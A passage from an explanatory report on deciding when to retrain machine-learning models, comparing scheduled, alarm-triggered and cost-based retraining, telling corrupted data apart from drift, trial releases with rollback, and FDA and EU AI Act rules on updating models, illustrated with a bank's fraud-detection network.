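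UPF had the lowest average cost over a range of prices on six of the seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. Several of the margins were tiny. The largest was on photographs of wild animals, the only test with neural networks, and it comes from only three trials. UPF scored 3.05 there, compared with 3.74 for the next best method and 2.50 for perfect foresight.

Using the 95th percentile instead of the median lowered the cost on five of six datasets, but by no more than about 4%. On the one dataset where Regol and colleagues tested wrong values of α, the total cost rose by more than 1% only when α was far off. Cash App, the payments company where three of the researchers work, says in its summary *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* that a rough estimate of α and some records of past performance are enough to use the method.

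Some banks can rule out retraining without a forecast. Let L be the largest difference in error between two models trained one period apart, on any period's data. Regol and colleagues prove that over T periods the best number of retrainings is at most

T − √(α/L)

If this is below 1, retraining cannot be worth its cost. With eight months and L = 0.02, that happens when α exceeds 0.98, which for the bank means that retraining costs more than about 59,000. The limit is cautious about ruling out retraining. On one artificial dataset, it did so only above α = 0.96, although the ideal schedule contained no retraining from about α = 0.5. The bank would also have to estimate L from past models, and a new kind of fraud could push L above that estimate.

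Forecasts based on past declines can work for gradual deterioration, but they give little warning of an abrupt change unlike any in the records. The bank still needs labels and a monitor to detect such changes.

### Fixed schedules and alarms

Many companies retrain on a fixed schedule or when an alarm goes off. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared these approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, each limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. Every new model took time to train and deploy. During that time, the old model stayed in use and no other retraining could start.

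Dasari compared three retraining policies with a model that was never retrained. The first policy retrained at even intervals, the second when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the third when ADWIN detected a change in the errors. The data were an artificial stream of 10,000 examples whose rule changed halfway through, records of normal and malicious network traffic, and loans that borrowers had repaid or defaulted on.

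What the model did between retrainings mattered most. In half of the comparisons between retraining policies, it made a small update after every example. None of those 54 comparisons showed a practically important difference, which Dasari defined as more than two percentage points of accuracy and a standardised effect above 0.5. On the artificial data, accuracy after the change was 77.4% with no retraining and 77.1% with scheduled retraining.

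When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, 44 of the 54 comparisons showed a difference that mattered. The table gives the accuracy of frozen models after the change in the artificial data. Dasari's "gradual" drift moves steadily from one rule to another, so it is incremental drift in this report's terms.

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
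| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN alarm | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrain | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The schedule did clearly better than both alarms under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, both alarms did better than the schedule, but the error threshold's lead was not statistically significant.

The threshold alarm triggered retraining too often. It was set at an error rate of 0.27, not far above the usual 0.238, so chance fluctuations kept setting it off. With short delays, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the rule changed and none afterwards, because it had used up its allowance. Longer delays raised its accuracy under abrupt drift from 49% to 72%, since a retraining in progress blocked further false alarms. ADWIN triggered retraining too rarely, and under gradual drift it used only 30% of the retrainings available to it.

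A schedule can set retrainings closer together than the company can deploy new models. If a new model takes 520 steps to go live and the schedule sets a retraining every 500, the company has to skip every second one and can use only about ten of an allowance of 20.

Dasari also considered a public dataset of 590,000 card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Between the first half and the second, 190 of its 428 features changed significantly (p < 0.001), whereas chance would produce less than one such result. Yet models trained on earlier payments did not consistently get worse on later ones, so a bank that retrained because so many inputs had changed would have gained little. Monitoring errors with ADWIN didn't work either, because fraud was so rare that the error rate fluctuated widely. In 51 of 54 trial settings, false alarms used up every allowed retraining before the point where the drift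 would have begun. Dasari left this dataset out of the main comparison because it showed no reliable loss of performance for retraining to repair.

The results for continual updating are hard to apply to a neural network at a bank. Dasari's model was a linear classifier, which does not suffer from loss of plasticity. It also received each label immediately after its prediction, whereas a bank's labels can arrive weeks later. Dasari expects delayed labels to make error-based alarms even less useful. The advantage of continual updating was also small on the loan data, where a continually updated model that was never retrained was 71.5% accurate, compared with 70.4% for a model frozen between scheduled retrainings.

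Alarms look better if the aim is to save money rather than to make the best use of a fixed allowance. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used to maintain models that predict failures in data centres, comparing fixed schedules with alarms from statistical tests on the inputs. With the best detector for each dataset, alarms used about 40% less energy than the schedule on data from Alibaba, about 8% less on data from Google and about 6% less on data from the storage company Backblaze, without a loss of accuracy.

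Choosing the detector is difficult. A test on all the inputs gave the best result on the Google data, but on the Alibaba data it never detected drift, so the model was not retrained and was at least four points less accurate than the retrained ones. The detector that worked best on the Alibaba data was so sensitive on the Google data that it used more energy than daily retraining. Running the detectors took less than 4% of the energy, so nearly all of the difference in energy use came from how often they triggered training.

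For a frozen network, retraining on a schedule therefore seems the safer starting point. The bank can switch to a detector once it has checked, by replaying past data, that the detector would have caught the changes that mattered. Dasari suggests retraining on a schedule and also after an alarm, but did not test this.

### Corrupted data that look like drift

Sometimes the fault is in the data feed, and retraining would teach the network to expect it. Suppose a software update makes a shop's terminals record amounts in cents instead of dollars, so that a $40 payment arrives as 4,000. The bank's network flags many ordinary payments as suspicious, and its rising error sets off a drift detector. If the bank retrains, the network learns that a recorded 4,000 is usually harmless. Once engineers repair the terminals, the network will let real $4,000 payments through.

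*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) defines corruption as a fault that changes the recorded inputs but not the relationship the model should learn. The recorded data alone may not be enough to distinguish corruption from concept drift, so someone has to find out how the numbers were produced. In the example, the fraud rate among payments recorded as 4,000 has fallen, which is also what concept drift would look like.

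Simple checks that need no labels can still catch many faults. Sadeghian and colleagues compare the average and spread of each input with its past values and look for too many missing entries or a value that has stopped changing. They also measure the typical change from one value to the next, because scrambled data can keep the same average and spread while losing their order. The checks caught 99.9% of the corrupted rows when the researchers replaced inputs with random values. They caught only 0.5% when the researchers changed the units of some inputs and deleted a few entries, a fault designed to stay below the checks' thresholds. The checks could also miss the cents-for-dollars fault if only a few terminals had it.

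### Trial release and rollback

Sadeghian and colleagues built these checks into a system called RAR that can retrain a model, alert a person or return to the previous model. It retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the examples in the training window have labels, and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points. If there are signs of trouble but one of these conditions isn't met, it alerts a person and leaves the model in place.

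A new model then goes through a trial release, which software engineers call a canary:

1. The new model handles a fifth of incoming cases until 300 of them have labels.
2. It handles all cases until another 600 have labels, while the old model scores the same cases in the background.
3. It replaces the old model permanently if it has done sufficiently better on the cases where exactly one of the two was right.

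For the last step, let a be the number of cases that only the new model got right and b the number that only the old one got right. The new model stays if

(a − b)/√(a + b) ≥ 1

With 100 such cases, it needs at least 55. This threshold is low, because a model no better than the old one would meet it about one time in six.

RAR rolls back to the old model if the new one does clearly worse during the trial or if the checks show lasting corruption. After a rollback caused by corruption, it blocks retraining until 200 inputs in a row have been clean or a time limit has passed.

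The procedure is slow when labels arrive late, because the system waits for them before training and again in each stage of the trial. A bank whose labels take 30 days to arrive would need more than 90 days to adopt a new network, so a three-week wave of fraud would end long before the new network was in use.

Sadeghian and colleagues compared RAR with simpler policies on eight real data streams and five with artificial changes, with mixed results. They counted each retraining as equivalent to a set number of wrong predictions. When that number was one, either regular or alarm-triggered retraining did best or tied for best on every stream. RAR beat alarm-triggered retraining on only three of the 13.

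At some higher retraining prices, RAR beat all three alternatives (regular retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and no retraining) on four streams. On the stream with an abrupt change, it did so when the price of one retraining was equivalent to between 237 and 961 errors. Below that range, RAR lost more by holding back from retraining than it saved, and above it, never retraining was better. The bank's price of 5,000, at 2 per error, is equivalent to 2,500 errors, which is above the range on all four streams. But the limits depend on how many cases each new model handles, so a bank with more payments could afford a higher price.

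RAR also did worse than plain alarm-triggered retraining on the stream with hidden corruption, a situation it was designed for. It rolled back a new model after the fault began in 22 of 30 runs, yet made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions on a stream of 539,383 examples. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute the loss partly to RAR's smaller training sets and partly to the type of model. Another possible reason is that the fault was permanent. If the terminals will never be repaired, the bank needs a network that has learned to read cents as dollars.

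Removing the trial release, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining required few resources. On two streams, the trial rejected more than 50 new models per run, many of which would have been improvements.

The fraud example shows why this can happen. A good new network saves 640 a day, but only 128 while it handles a fifth of payments in the trial, so the trial costs the bank 512 a day in lost savings. If the new network is instead as bad as the one that flags everything after the wave has ended, releasing it fully would cost 1,280 a day. The trial reduces this to 256, a saving of 1,024. If the bank would notice the failure equally quickly with or without the trial, the trial pays only if more than a third of new networks are that bad. A bank that has already compared the two networks on recent labelled payments should rarely release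 a network that bad.

The calculation changes if a single bad release could do great harm, as in a hospital. It also leaves out some benefits that Sadeghian and colleagues found. On the streams with artificial changes, before the change occurred, RAR retrained between an eighth and a third as often as the alarm-triggered policy. The pause after corruption also worked, at least on a stream they built to test it after an earlier test had shown no effect. In all 30 runs, a version with a fixed pause was still unable to retrain when real drift arrived, while RAR had resumed shortly before. RAR's accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the fixed pause.

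These experiments used decision trees on tables of data, with a second simple model on a few streams, so the effect sizes may not carry over to neural networks. Settings that helped on some streams hurt on others. The bank can still adopt the easiest parts without the full system. It can check the inputs before any retraining, run a new network in the background where its errors do no harm, and keep the old network ready to restore.

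### What regulators require

Some companies also need a regulator's approval for a retrained model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get future updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and once it approves them, the company can make the planned changes without another submission.

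The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the company must make the changes exactly as planned. Such a plan suits foreseeable updates, such as yearly retraining on data from newer patients, with the same inputs and a required minimum accuracy. It helps less with unexpected changes, since a company that wrote a plan for a sepsis model in 2019 could hardly have included a COVID-19 test as a future input.

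The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include some used in medicine and hiring, in a similar way. *Recital 128* of the Act explains the rule on "substantial modification". If a change may affect whether a system complies with the Act, or if the system's intended purpose changes, it counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. Changes to a system that continues to learn in use are exempt if the company determined them beforehand and the original assessment covered them.

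These obligations do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) puts the new dates in late 2027 or 2028 and reports that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

How the rule will treat ordinary retraining is uncertain. Schnurr gives the example of a company that regularly retrains a program for ranking job applicants on the latest twelve months of applications. The inputs and purpose stay the same, but the program may become slightly more accurate for some demographic groups and less accurate for others. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on what the first assessment covered. A provider that expects to retrain therefore has good reason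 to describe the procedure in that assessment, although this adds work at the start.

An approved update to one system can also cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. If the first program's maker recalibrates it on newer patients, its estimates may become more accurate but fall outside the range on which the ward program's maker tested that program. This is a covariate shift for the ward program, and its alarms can become less reliable even though nobody has modified it.
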